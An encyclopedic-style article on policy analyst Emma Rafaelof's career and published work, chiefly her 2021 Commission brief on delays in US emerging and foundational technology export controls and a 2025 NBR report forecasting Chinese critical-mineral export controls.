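# Emma Rafaelof: career and published work on US–China technology policy

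## Education, career and work with DigiChina

Emma Rafaelof is an American policy analyst who works on Chinese technology policy, trade and export controls, which are government rules that ban sending certain goods, software or technology abroad or require a licence to do so. She has worked on these issues at two trade associations, in several parts of the US government and at a national laboratory.

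Her latest confirmed post is at the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents the American chip industry in Washington. She joined in March 2025 as a senior manager of global policy, according to her SIA staff biography, *Emma Rafaelof*. SIA's staff list, *SIA Team*, which has a 2025 copyright line, lists her under the same title. Her public profiles show no later post, but none has a date after 2025, so she may have moved since.

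SIA's two descriptions of her job differ slightly. The biography lists her regions as India, Canada and Latin America, and her subjects include trade policy and export controls. The staff list adds Greater China to her regions but gives no subjects for her, while it lists export controls for three of her colleagues. The difference bears on whether she still works on China, which was the centre of her career before this job. Neither page has an exact date, so it is unclear whether SIA added China to her regions later or removed it. Export controls matter to SIA's members because they determine which chips and chip-making machines a company may sell to Chinese customers.

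### Education and languages

Rafaelof has a bachelor's degree from the University of Colorado Boulder and a master's in Asian Studies from George Washington University. According to DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses Chinese digital policy documents, the bachelor's degree was a triple major in Chinese language and literature, English literature and Asian Studies, with a minor in Japanese.

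Her DigiChina biography does not mention the master's, and none of her profiles gives a year for either degree. She had the master's by December 2020, since an archived copy of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Commission Staff* from that month lists it. Congress created the Commission, her employer at the time, in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. The DigiChina biography is older, so she may not have finished the degree when it was written, though short biographies can also omit degrees for other reasons.

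Both profiles describe Rafaelof as fluent in Mandarin, but they differ on her Japanese. DigiChina lists "limited working proficiency", a phrase US government agencies use for level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. *Emma M. Rafaelof*, a more recent profile from the National Bureau of Asian Research, a research institute where she is a fellow, lists only "proficiency" and adds that she is studying Hebrew, Arabic and Korean. Neither organisation cites a test result. People usually write their own profiles, so these descriptions are best read as her own estimates.

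### Early work and the Information Technology Industry Council

Before she went into policy full time, Rafaelof managed start-ups that worked on language learning and business development, and did video editing and web and graphic design. This work appears only in her older biographies, without company names or dates. The later ones begin with an internship at the Office of the US Trade Representative, the agency in the president's executive office that negotiates trade agreements and handles trade disputes. She worked on technology policy and intellectual property in its Office of China Affairs. The internship came before 2016, but its exact dates are not public.

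From 2016 to 2020 she worked for the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association of technology companies, where she was a senior manager of policy for Asia. According to the National Bureau of Asian Research, she represented more than 75 international companies and worked on cybersecurity, privacy, international trade and global standardisation.

A technical standard is a shared specification, like those behind Wi-Fi and 5G, that lets products from different makers work together. Committees of engineers from competing companies write most of these standards. If a large country writes its own version, foreign companies have to redesign their products to sell there, and those that belong to a trade association like ITI will raise the problem with the association.

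Naomi Wilson, ITI's senior director for policy in Asia, presented its position on Chinese standards at a Commission hearing in March 2020. The views described here are hers and ITI's and should not be read as Rafaelof's. Wilson (2020), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, described a Chinese system that the government directs more closely than its American or European counterparts and that is less open to foreigners. She said some technical committees kept foreign companies out of decisions. Companies had also complained that they must take on a committee's entire workload or stay away, which could mean going through hundreds of pages of Mandarin specifications at one meeting. This system produced what she called "China-unique" standards, which often followed specifications that Chinese companies already used and so gave those companies a head start.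 Wilson credited Beijing with some reform, including a 2019 law that opens the committees to foreign companies, but she wanted to see how officials would apply it. She also thought that China had slowed its own move to 4G by insisting on its own 3G standard, TD-SCDMA. She was fairly relaxed about Chinese behaviour in international standards bodies. Government rewards for submissions had led some participants to submit irrelevant proposals or split one proposal into many. She thought this wasted other people's time but had not given China undue influence, and that American and multinational companies were still regarded as the most influential.

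When Wilson counted the proposals that committees accept and the standards that the market adopts, non-Chinese companies still led. China appears to be taking over the standards bodies if one counts its participants and proposals instead. She also pointed to a remedy already in use at 3GPP, the body that writes the specifications for 5G, where some working groups had begun to allow each company only one contribution per agenda item. Her evidence from self-driving cars is weaker. China had written many standards for them yet came 20th in a 2019 ranking by the accountancy firm KPMG, while the United States came fourth. But that ranking measured how ready countries were for the cars, not their influence over international standards.

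ITI's members knew these committees first-hand and had a commercial interest in staying on them. Wilson urged the government to encourage American participation in international bodies, not impede it. She named the May 2019 changes to the Entity List, an export control that requires a licence for sales to listed companies, among the policies that worried her industry. The Commerce Department had just added the Chinese telecoms company Huawei to the list, and American engineers were unsure whether they could still discuss technology with Huawei's staff at a standards meeting. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission took a more suspicious view. *The China Model* (2020), a section of its annual report that drew on the same hearing, treated technical standards as a means for Beijing to pursue "its geopolitical goals".

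Rafaelof moved from ITI to the Commission that year. Her profiles do not give the month, so it is unclear which one she was working for when Wilson testified.

### Government and laboratory posts

Rafaelof was a policy analyst on the Commission's Economics and Trade team from 2020 to 2022. The Commission had twelve commissioners and eighteen full-time professional staff at the end of 2020. The National Bureau of Asian Research lists her subjects there as technology, export controls, trade policy, sanctions, Hong Kong and China–Korea relations. A 2021 brief on export controls dates from this period.

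She then worked in the policy office of the Department of Homeland Security until February 2024. She started in 2022 or later, but her profiles do not give the date. She worked on cases before two committees that decide how much foreign ownership to allow in sensitive American businesses.

The better known of the two is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risk. The Treasury chairs it, and several other departments, including Homeland Security, are members. When a foreign company wants to buy an American one, the two sides can notify the committee, and for some kinds of deal they must. The members have 45 days for a first review and, if they still have concerns, another 45 for an investigation. They may clear the deal as it stands or negotiate conditions with the buyer, such as limits on who can see the American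 company's data. If no conditions would be enough, the case can go to the president, who can prohibit the purchase.

Team Telecom is the informal name of a smaller committee that reviews foreign ownership in US telecoms licences. The attorney general chairs it, and the departments of Defense and Homeland Security are the other members. A company needs a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to carry calls between the United States and other countries, or to land an undersea cable in the United States. If the applicant has substantial foreign owners, the FCC generally asks Team Telecom for advice. The committee can recommend that the FCC grant the licence, grant it on conditions or refuse it, and it can also review existing licences. The FCC makes the final decision.

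Accounts of Rafaelof's role differ slightly. The Semiconductor Industry Association calls her a policy analyst who reviewed CFIUS and Team Telecom cases. The National Bureau of Asian Research says she represented the department in the reviews, which suggests that she also spoke for it in front of other agencies. Both may well be true, since an analyst who prepares a case often presents it too. Her profiles name no cases, which is normal for this work because the law keeps companies' CFIUS filings confidential.

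In February 2024 she became a research analyst at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a Department of Energy laboratory best known for scientific research that also advises the government on controlling access to sensitive technology. She supported projects for the State and Energy departments, working on technological competition between the United States and China, supply chains, research security (the protection of research from theft and covert foreign influence) and strategic trade controls (also called export controls). She stayed for about a year before moving to SIA.

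Alongside her job at the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), Rafaelof is a nonresident fellow of the National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR), an American institute that studies Asia for policymakers. The only date the SIA gives for the fellowship is "as of 2025". Nonresident fellows normally write or speak for the institute while holding a main job elsewhere. Rafaelof is first author of a 2025 NBR report on China's export controls.

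### DigiChina

Rafaelof also has a page at DigiChina, which is not an employer like the others. The project began at New America, a think tank in Washington. One of its first major translations was of the artificial intelligence plan that China's State Council issued in July 2017. It became a joint effort with Stanford University in June 2019, as Tai and Webster (2019) announced in *DigiChina Digest*. An initiative on the ethics and governance of AI at the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center has also supported the project.

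DigiChina's work is based on the idea that Chinese officials and companies publish a good deal about their intentions, but few people abroad can read it. A network of contributors translates laws, regulations, policymakers' commentaries and corporate strategies into English and analyzes them. Fourteen specialists contributed to its first special report, on Chinese AI policy, in October 2019.

People from industry also take part in DigiChina. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Luo, Sacks et al., 2020), a DigiChina paper, described how Washington had come to regulate high technology on national security grounds after decades of a more hands-off approach. Naomi Wilson, the ITI witness, co-wrote it. It would therefore not have been odd for an ITI employee to write for DigiChina, and Rafaelof may have come to the project the same way.

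Her DigiChina page has a biography from her time at ITI, which nobody has updated since she left in 2020. It lists no role at DigiChina and no dates. The same text appears in New America's *Emma Rafaelof*. The DigiChina page also has a heading for publications below the biography, as one would expect for a contributor, so she most likely contributed to at least one piece while she was at ITI.

It is less clear which DigiChina piece Rafaelof worked on. DigiChina's *Translation* (2020) is an English version of the draft Data Security Law that the Chinese government released for comment that summer. The subject is close to her work on privacy and cybersecurity at ITI, but it is unconfirmed whether she contributed to the translation. A week later, DigiChina published an accompanying analysis by other people, *Five Important Takeaways From China’s Draft Data Security Law* (2020). Gorman (2021),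 in *China’s Data Ambitions*, credits it to Samm Sacks, Qiheng Chen and Graham Webster.

Citations are of limited help in showing who worked on the translations, because DigiChina's contributors often translate in groups. When Gorman cites the project's translation of another Chinese bill, on personal information, she names Rogier Creemers and shortens the rest of the team to "et al." A translator listed later can do a good share of the work and still not be named in other people's footnotes.

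## Work at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2020 to 2022

### How the Commission works

The Commission is part of the legislative branch and cannot make or enforce rules. It reports to Congress every year and recommends changes in law or policy. Leaders of both parties in Congress appoint its commissioners.

Much of the year's work goes into the annual report. The commissioners hold public hearings where officials, academics, lawyers and business people testify. The staff run the hearings and help research and draft the chapters. The 2025 report drew on six hearings and 50 expert witnesses and made 28 recommendations, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *U.S.-China Economic Security Review Commission Releases 2025 Report to Congress* (2025). The latest, the *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), came out on 18 November 2026.

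The Commission also publishes staff papers and research it pays outsiders to do. The staff papers carry less weight than the annual report because the commissioners do not necessarily agree with them.

Rafaelof's team, Economics and Trade, was one of two research teams and had six people in December 2020, going by the Commission's staff page.

### The two laws behind *Unfinished Business*

On 1 June 2021 the Commission published *Unfinished Business*, a brief on export controls and foreign investment. Rafaelof is the only author on the title page, so its arguments can be attributed to her more directly than those in ITI's testimony on standards. According to a disclaimer at the end, the staff prepared the brief at the Commission's request, and neither the Commission nor any commissioner necessarily endorses it.

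The brief covers two laws that Congress passed in August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) gave a permanent legal basis to export controls on dual-use goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. The previous statute, from 1979, had expired in 2001. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) let CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, also review some stakes too small to give the investor control of a company.

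Section 1758 of ECRA connects the two. It requires the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, and the Commerce Department to control their export. ECRA defines neither term, but emerging technologies are roughly those still in development, such as quantum computing, and foundational ones are mature technologies that still matter, such as older generations of semiconductors. Under FIRRMA, any technology the government identifies this way also counts as a "critical technology", the category that determines which small stakes in technology companies CFIUS may examine.

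CFIUS therefore depends on Commerce. David Hanke, a former Senate aide who worked on drafting FIRRMA, told the Commission in September 2021 that the Senate's version would have let CFIUS decide for itself which further technologies were essential to national security. He said that companies that wanted to expand in China lobbied against this at the last minute, and House negotiators had the decision moved to Commerce. Hanke also listed ITI, where Rafaelof worked at the time of the bill, among the business groups that supported the final FIRRMA, partly because it came paired with ECRA.

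### An example: a Chinese fund and a start-up

Suppose a Chinese fund wants a 10 percent stake and a board seat in an American start-up that develops machine-learning software. The start-up holds no sensitive personal data and runs no critical infrastructure, and no export control covers its software.

If Commerce uses Section 1758 to add the software to the Commerce Control List, its list of dual-use items, it must require a licence at least for exports to countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The start-up would then need a licence to send the software to the fund in Beijing. It would generally also need one to show controlled source code to a Chinese director visiting its California office, because US rules treat that as an export.

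The listing also makes the software a critical technology under CFIUS rules. The committee can review a minority stake in a company that develops such technology if the investor gets access to technical information that is not public, a seat or observer's place on the board, or a say in decisions about the technology. The fund would get a board seat. Under a rule from September 2020, the two sides must file before they close the deal if the start-up would need an export licence to send its technology to this investor. It would need one, so they must file, but they can use a short form of about five pages.

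If Commerce never lists the software, the start-up can generally send it to the fund without a licence, unless the fund is on the Entity List or the software is meant for a military user. CFIUS cannot review the investment, so the fund takes its board seat and learns about the company's research plans, staff and suppliers. CFIUS could review the deal only if the fund were buying control of the company, which its older power over takeovers covers regardless of the technology. Hanke gave the Commission nearly the same example, with a state-owned enterprise as the investor. He called it a worst case that might be unlikely but was legal at the time.

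### What Commerce had done, and the gaps Rafaelof found

Rafaelof reviewed ten requirements in the two laws and found that agencies had met all but two, the list of emerging technologies and the list of foundational technologies. She may have been generous about one of the others, a review of licensing rules for countries under arms embargoes that was due in May 2019. She marked it as done, with a footnote that Commerce had never directly confirmed finishing it, and Hanke was still asking about it three months later.

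Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which was in charge of the lists, asked the public about 45 sample technologies in 14 categories in November 2018 and received 246 responses. In January 2020 it put a temporary control on software that uses neural networks to analyse geospatial images, and it renewed the control a year later. In June 2020 it controlled 24 items related to chemical and biological weapons, the first that it called emerging technologies. Rafaelof noted that these seemed to come from BIS's continuing talks with other countries rather than from the 14 categories. BIS proposed a control on gene-editing software in November 2020 and had not finished it when she wrote.

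BIS had done less on foundational technologies. It waited until August 2020 to ask for comments, and its request named no technologies and asked how to define the term. It received 54 comments and published nothing further. An advisory committee of 19 experts from industry and universities, which was supposed to help, first met under its new mandate in May 2020. By the time of the brief, it had met only twice more, with no visible result.

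Rafaelof thought the lack of complete lists hurt CFIUS most, because nobody could say how many deals it should have been reviewing. Her main evidence came from artificial intelligence. According to researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, American AI start-ups took in just over $17 billion of foreign investment in 2019 and 2020, and undisclosed funding might be twice as large. She argued that clear definitions would probably have forced some of these investors to file with CFIUS. That seems right, but the $17 billion came from all foreign countries, so it gives little idea of how much Chinese investment CFIUS was missing.

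Her other case was Ekso Bionics, a Californian company that makes robotic exoskeletons. In May 2020 CFIUS stopped it from forming a joint venture with Chinese investors, although BIS had not yet decided what to control in robotics. Because CFIUS acted without a list, the case is better evidence of unclear rules than of missing powers. Rafaelof pointed out that the committee can also call in deals that nobody has reported. That would not help with the unlisted start-up above, since CFIUS can call in only deals it has the power to review.

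Rafaelof also worried that, while BIS deliberated, companies could keep exporting technologies that it might later control. Her examples were gene editing, which could make biological weapons easier to develop, and surveillance software. BIS had named face and voice recognition among its 45 samples but had not controlled them. Instead, it had put several surveillance companies on the Entity List, and the State Department had issued guidance to exporters. Rafaelof thought the Entity List worked well against particular bad actors, but that controlling the technology itself would better address a broad risk. She also suspected that uncertainty was deterring foreign investors. Foreign direct investment in the United States fell 37.7 percent in 2019, though she noted that it was falling worldwide and that uncertainty was only one likely cause.

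Elsewhere, the brief mentions artificial intelligence mostly as an example of a technology that is hard to define. The 2018 notice had divided it into eleven parts, including computer vision, natural language processing and AI chips. Rafaelof reported academic support for controlling the machines that make chips rather than the chips themselves, which have many commercial uses. The Commerce Department restricted both the machines and the chips in October 2022.

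She closed with six questions for Congress, including whether Commerce's inspector general should investigate the delay and whether Commerce was the right department to run export controls. A task force of House Republicans had already suggested in September 2020 that another agency might take over the work on emerging and foundational technologies.

### Reactions and the September 2021 hearing

On the day of publication, Reuters quoted Rafaelof's finding that Commerce "has, to date, failed to carry out its responsibilities" in Freifeld's *US agency not doing its job to halt tech to China's military* (2021). In its reply to Reuters, Commerce did not directly address the missing list. It said it had published four rules on emerging technologies, with more to come, tightened controls on military users, and added companies to the Entity List. Eric Hirschhorn, a former Commerce under secretary,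 called the criticism unfair. He said that controls have to be specific, which limits what Commerce can do about emerging technologies, and that foundational technologies are by definition widely available abroad.

Press accounts tended not to distinguish Rafaelof's views from the Commission's. The South China Morning Post, in *US ‘may exacerbate national security risks’ with unclear China tech restrictions*, named her as the author but reported that the Commission had asked Congress to look into the delays. Rafaelof had raised these as questions for Congress to consider, and the commissioners had not adopted them.

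The Commission took up controls on emerging and foundational technologies at a hearing on 8 September 2021. In his prepared statement, Jeremy Pelter, the acting head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), mentioned a report "issued by a Commission policy analyst" and said there were "misunderstandings" about the bureau's work. He said BIS would not produce a separate list because it was adding new items to the Commerce Control List as it went along. It had so far controlled 37 emerging technologies, through rules in May 2019 and in January, June and October 2020. Rafaelof had discussed only the January and June rules, so she understated what BIS had done. Pelter cited no comparable controls on foundational technologies, for which BIS was still preparing proposals for other countries to consider.

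Pelter's main defence was that controls work best when several countries adopt them together. Other countries had agreed to 36 of the 37 controls. He argued that if the United States alone restricts a product that foreign companies also sell, China buys it from them and American companies lose the revenue that pays for their research. He gave the example of satellites. The United States began treating commercial spacecraft as military goods in 1999, and the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 percent in 1996–98 to 41 percent in 2002–05. Other factors may have contributed to the fall, but in a later BIS survey companies put lost sales from 2009 to 2012 at roughly $1 billion to $2 billion.

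Some commissioners were unimpressed. "It's been three years, and we've done almost nothing," said Derek Scissors, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Can Look to Speed Up Emerging, Foundational Tech Effort* (2021). Pelter told them he took the criticism to heart, but he would not give a timetable.

Hanke quoted Rafaelof's brief and agreed with it. He added that it can take two or three years to get a control through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than 40 countries that agree on dual-use controls by consensus. A start-up can raise its money and change its product long before that. He also thought that investment carries risks of its own, because a foreign director learns about a company's plans and people, which is closer to espionage than to export. Hanke proposed returning to the Senate's version of FIRRMA and letting CFIUS choose which technologies to look at, without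 requiring an export control. This would largely avoid Pelter's objection, since American exporters would lose no sales. Hanke had a stake in the argument, as he had helped to write the law and was advising clients on CFIUS cases.

Kevin Wolf, who ran export administration at Commerce from 2010 to 2017, was more sympathetic to the bureau. Rafaelof had cited a legal analysis of ECRA that he co-wrote, and he had read her brief. In his written testimony he pointed out that the law requires a "regular, ongoing interagency process", not a separate list. He thought the underlying cause of the delay was that nobody had decided what "national security" meant once the concern went beyond weapons. Experts can take a missile apart and list the components to control, but they cannot do that with artificial intelligence, much of which is know-how spread across many countries. Until an administration settled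 on a definition, he argued, no one could tell whether BIS was moving too slowly or too fast. He asked Congress for patience and more money for the agencies. For people who wanted a list, he suggested tagging the items on the Commerce Control List that came from Section 1758.

Wolf and Pelter had the stronger argument about the list. Rafaelof's table includes "create and maintain a list" as a requirement of ECRA, but the law does not explicitly require one, even if its drafters expected lists, as Hanke said they did. Her complaint about delay is still valid. Three years after the law passed, BIS had issued no controls on foundational technologies, and Wolf himself could not explain why it had taken two years just to request comments.

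### What followed

In May 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule on four marine toxins, *Commerce Control List* (2022). In it, BIS announced that it would stop sorting technologies into emerging and foundational and call them all "Section 1758 technologies". The toxins were hard to classify because they occur naturally, so they might count as foundational, but the new methods for making and purifying them might count as emerging. BIS admitted that sorting technologies this way had sometimes delayed controls. The change made no difference to CFIUS, because a Section 1758 technology is a critical technology under either name.

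This partly supported Rafaelof's criticism, but BIS did not adopt her remedy. She had wanted clear definitions that companies could plan around, and BIS decided it could move faster without them. BIS acted fairly quickly on the toxins. It had proposed to control them unilaterally, but by January 2023 it was adding them to its list as part of a package agreed with the Australia Group, the countries that coordinate controls on chemical and biological weapons, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023). Concern about the bureau's speed persisted, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, mentioned it in a later review of BIS's staff and funding.

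In November 2025, after Rafaelof had left, the commissioners answered her question about whether Commerce should run export controls. The first recommendation in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) is that Congress consider merging BIS with the Treasury office that runs sanctions and with export control offices from the State and Defense departments. The new body would have access to real-time intelligence and report to one cabinet official or to the president. Wolf had also told the 2021 hearing that the agencies should eventually combine, at least for licensing.

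The commissioners made their recommendation because they were worried about China getting around existing controls, whereas Rafaelof was worried about technologies that Commerce had not yet controlled. Their recommendation does not mention her brief. They expected a merger to take years, so they also asked Congress to strengthen BIS in the meantime, with tracking technology for advanced chips and rewards for people who report violations.

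## The 2025 report on China's export controls

In January 2025 Rafaelof turned from American export controls to Chinese ones. NBR's *Charting China's Export Controls* describes how China's system works, how Chinese companies reacted to the 2023 controls, and which raw materials Beijing might control next. She wrote it with three colleagues from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory: research analyst Taylore Roth, physicist Mykael SooTho, and adviser John VerWey. They do not state who wrote which part, so its claims should be attributed to all four. Rafaelof does not appear to have published anything further on the subject.

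Their main concern is critical minerals, raw materials such as gallium and germanium that important industries need and few countries supply.

### China's laws and licences

China began to build its present export control system in the 1990s, after foreign governments criticised its sales of nuclear and missile goods. The Foreign Trade Law of 1994, one of the two laws behind the system, lets the government restrict or ban exports for eleven reasons, including national security and public health. Officials apply it mainly through a catalogue of technologies, which the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology update together. Companies may not export a "prohibited" technology and need a licence for a "restricted" one. In December 2023 the two ministries prohibited exports of several technologies for refining rare earths, a group of 17 metals, some of which are used in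 powerful magnets. They updated the catalogue again in July 2025 and added technologies for making lithium-ion batteries, according to a translation by CSET (2025).

The Export Control Law took effect in December 2020 and mainly covers dual-use goods. The Ministry of Commerce and the customs administration publish the list of controlled goods, identified by customs code. Article 44 makes people and companies outside China liable for breaking Chinese controls. Article 48 allows "reciprocal measures" against a country that abuses export controls in ways that harm China. In September 2024 the State Council, China's cabinet, also claimed power over goods made abroad with Chinese materials or technology, much as the United States does over foreign chips made with American technology.

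The NBR authors write that the Foreign Trade Law generally covers technologies related to weapons of mass destruction, while the Export Control Law covers dual-use items. That is hard to reconcile with the Foreign Trade Law's catalogue, which includes rare earth technologies. Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of trade law, draws a more useful distinction in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*. Under the Foreign Trade Law's rules, a technology counts as exported only when it crosses the border. Under the Export Control Law, giving a technology to a foreigner inside China also counts as exporting it.

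The State Council and the Central Military Commission have the final say over controls, but the Ministry of Commerce handles most of the administration. A company that wants to export gallium applies through the ministry's website and takes paper documents to its provincial commerce office. It must supply the contract, a technical description of the goods, and a certificate that names the end user and end use. The provincial office forwards the application to Beijing, where the ministry decides or, in some cases, asks the State Council. The company then collects its licence from the provincial office.

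China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. It does not belong to the Australia Group, the Wassenaar Arrangement or the Missile Technology Control Regime, though its control lists cover some of the same technologies as theirs. The four authors call the match partial but do not compare the lists item by item.

### Gallium

On 3 July 2023 China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium. Chipmakers use both, and China had about 98 percent of the world's production capacity for gallium and 60 percent for germanium. Industry commentators mostly saw the move as retaliation for the American chip controls of October 2022.

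China directly supplied only about 21 percent of US gallium metal imports between 2019 and 2022, and about 6 percent of US gallium arsenide wafer imports in 2022. The United States imports far more gallium as wafers than as metal, and it gets the wafers from companies such as Freiberger in Germany and Sumitomo in Japan, which make them from Chinese metal. The NBR report points out that China can still restrict US supply by licensing sales to these companies on terms that exclude American customers.

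By September 2024 Chinese gallium exports had risen above their level before the controls, and Germany, Russia, Belgium and Japan were receiving gallium and germanium again. The trade data showed no gallium going to the United States or the Netherlands, which had joined the American restrictions on chip-making machines. The authors date this gap from July 2023 in one passage and from the start of 2024 in another. They infer that the ministry decides licences largely by destination. The pattern supports this inference, but customs data cannot show whether the ministry refused licences or exporters stopped applying.

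In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls again, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The direct ban changed little for gallium, because the United States was already receiving none from China. The bigger change was a ban on companies in other countries passing the minerals on to the United States. Xue Gong, in RSIS's *From “Apprentice” to Practitioner* (2026), calls this the first time Beijing used its export controls to claim authority abroad.

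American companies could not easily replace gallium. The United States mined none and had no government stockpile, and only one company, in New York, recycled it. The smelting company Nyrstar planned a $150 million plant in Tennessee that could recover 40 tons of gallium and 30 tons of germanium a year, but it expected to need about two years once it had funding. New producers also face the risk that Chinese companies will flood the market. Price swings that began in China helped close gallium plants in Germany, Kazakhstan and Hungary between 2013 and 2016.

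China suspended the ban for a year in November 2025 as part of a truce with Washington. It has since extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), a report in the state-owned newspaper Global Times. A separate ban on dual-use exports to the American military has stayed in force.

### How Chinese companies responded

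Chinese exporters rushed to ship gallium, germanium and graphite before the licence rules took effect. Exports then dropped sharply, but later mostly recovered. Exports of graphite, which is used in battery anodes and came under control in October 2023, recovered even to the United States.

The NBR report had less evidence of companies' views, mainly a few interviews in the Chinese press. Chihong Zinc and Germanium expected little trouble because it sells mostly within China. Yunnan Germanium, the country's largest supplier, could not yet judge the effect. Beijing Tongmei, a subsidiary of the American company AXT, was more exposed because exports brought in as much as 60 percent of its income between 2019 and 2021. It obtained licences for some customers. Gallium and germanium prices rose, so a supplier without a licence could recover some of its losses by selling in China. Graphite suppliers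 could not do the same because a glut kept prices down.

The authors conclude that Beijing tries to spare its own exporters. They cite the ministry's instructions to applicants, which warn about common mistakes such as missing signatures. The recovery in exports is better evidence, since any licensing office wants complete forms. The authors also note that the ban on exporting magnet-making technology could hurt Chinese business. It might force the magnet maker JL Mag, which had planned a $100 million plant in Mexico, to keep most of the work in China.

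The 2025 report does not cover smuggling, which has since become a concern for Beijing. In June 2026 the Chinese ministry announced a hotline and possible rewards for people who report violations, including shipments through third countries, according to Global Times' *China improves reporting system for strategic mineral export control violations* (2026).

### How the forecast works

The four authors began with materials that matter to technologies in which the United States is vulnerable. They used international trade data and earlier NBR research on supply chains, probably including Roth (2023) in *Critical Technology Supply Chains in the Asia-Pacific*. They then scored sixteen materials on four criteria.

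| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| China's share of extraction or production | 5 if over 75%; 3 if over 50%; 1 if over 25% |
| Share of its production that China exports | −5 if at least 75%; −3 if at least 50%; −1 if at least 25% |
| Importance to the US government | 3 for each of two defence materials lists; 1 to 5 more for federal investment, from $50 million up to $10 billion |
| Chokepoint | 5 if the concentration index is at least 0.25 and China's market share is over 33%; 3 if at least 0.15 and over 20%; 1 if China's share is at least 10% |

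The second criterion subtracts points because Beijing is less likely to restrict a product if its own companies depend on selling it abroad. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index in the last row is the sum of the squares of each supplier's market share. If China supplies 40 percent of a market and two other countries supply 30 percent each, the index is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09, or 0.34, and the material gets all five points.

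Graphite, manganese and rare earths scored highest, with 17 points each out of a possible 21. Cobalt scored 15, while germanium, nickel and tungsten each scored 14 and antimony scored 12. Gallium scored only 9, near the bottom, although China had already restricted its export.

Part of the reason is an apparent mistake. Gallium gets three points for Chinese dominance, although China's 98 percent share should earn five. It gets just one point as a chokepoint, probably because wafers made from Chinese metal are attributed to Germany and Japan in the trade data. With full marks on both, it would have 15 points and tie with cobalt. The method therefore seems to miss the indirect dependence that the authors describe well in their account of gallium. It also gives a lot of weight to American priorities, which can contribute as many as 11 points. Nickel ties with germanium despite scoring nothing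 for Chinese dominance.

The NBR authors call the method a first pass, admit that it is "not statistically rigorous", and give no probabilities or dates. As evidence that it works, they report that a draft had identified antimony before China controlled it in August 2024. This is a weak test. The draft is not public, and antimony is only eighth in the published ranking. China had also introduced reporting rules for exporters in late 2023, which industry analysts took as a sign of coming controls. The trade articles that the authors cite on those rules are about rare earths, tungsten, antimony and silver. China later controlled the first three, so anyone watching only the reporting rules would have done about as well.

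### The forecast and the controls of 2025

The authors expected new controls on critical minerals and on equipment for processing them. The first came within weeks, in February 2025, when China required licences for products of tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, indium and molybdenum, as I-Connect007's *China's New Critical Mineral Restrictions Will Cause Disruption Across Defense, Renewable Energy* (2025) reported. Of the five, only tungsten was among the sixteen materials.

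In April China added seven rare earths to its export controls, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets in electric cars and missiles withstand heat. The Asia Group's *Industry Risks and Responses to China's Export Controls on Critical Minerals* describes this as a direct response to American tariffs. Chou writes in *China's Bureaucratic Playbook* that by early June, car industry officials were warning that stocks of some components would last only days.

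China announced a much larger package on 9 October. It covered five more rare earths, equipment and technology for processing them, superhard materials such as industrial diamonds, and some lithium batteries and graphite for anodes. It also applied to goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths.

When the report came out, China had not yet imposed controls of this kind on twelve of the sixteen materials. By April it had controlled two of the twelve, rare earths and tungsten, which were both among the five with the highest scores. Two materials picked at random would both be in the top five about 15 percent of the time, so the result is encouraging but could be luck. Manganese, cobalt and nickel scored at least as high as tungsten, but none of the main rounds of controls in 2025 targeted them as raw materials. The forecast about equipment was also right, though it came from the authors' reading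 of Chinese policy and not from the scores.

They were less accurate about what would prompt the controls and whom the controls would affect. They expected Beijing to retaliate in the sectors that American policy had targeted. China imposed the April controls in response to tariffs on almost all goods, and applied them to exports to every country, as CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* notes. The October rules on foreign-made goods were less of a surprise because the authors had described the legal power behind them, which China had claimed a few months before the report came out.

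### Truces and company lists

At the end of October 2025, Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a truce. China suspended the October package for a year, and Washington suspended a rule that extended US controls to companies at least half owned by listed ones. On 9 November 2026, the day before the Chinese suspension was due to end, Beijing extended it to 10 January 2027 while the two governments negotiated, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The truce never covered the April licences, which remain in force, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out. The NBR scores rank materials that China might control, but they don't help predict how long a control will last or what Beijing might accept for lifting it.

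The measures against Japan were further from anything the method could predict, because it considers only American vulnerabilities. China imposed targeted controls on Japan in January 2026, after a dispute over Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan in November 2025. In the first two months, Chinese exports of controlled products to Japan fell 43 percent and rare earth shipments fell 78 percent, according to CSIS. In February, China put 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and 20 on a watch list. It added another 20 to each list in June, as Xinhua's *China adds 20 Japanese entities to export control list* (2026) reported. No one may send dual-use goods of Chinese origin to organisations on the control list, and those on the watch list face stricter checks on how they use such goods.

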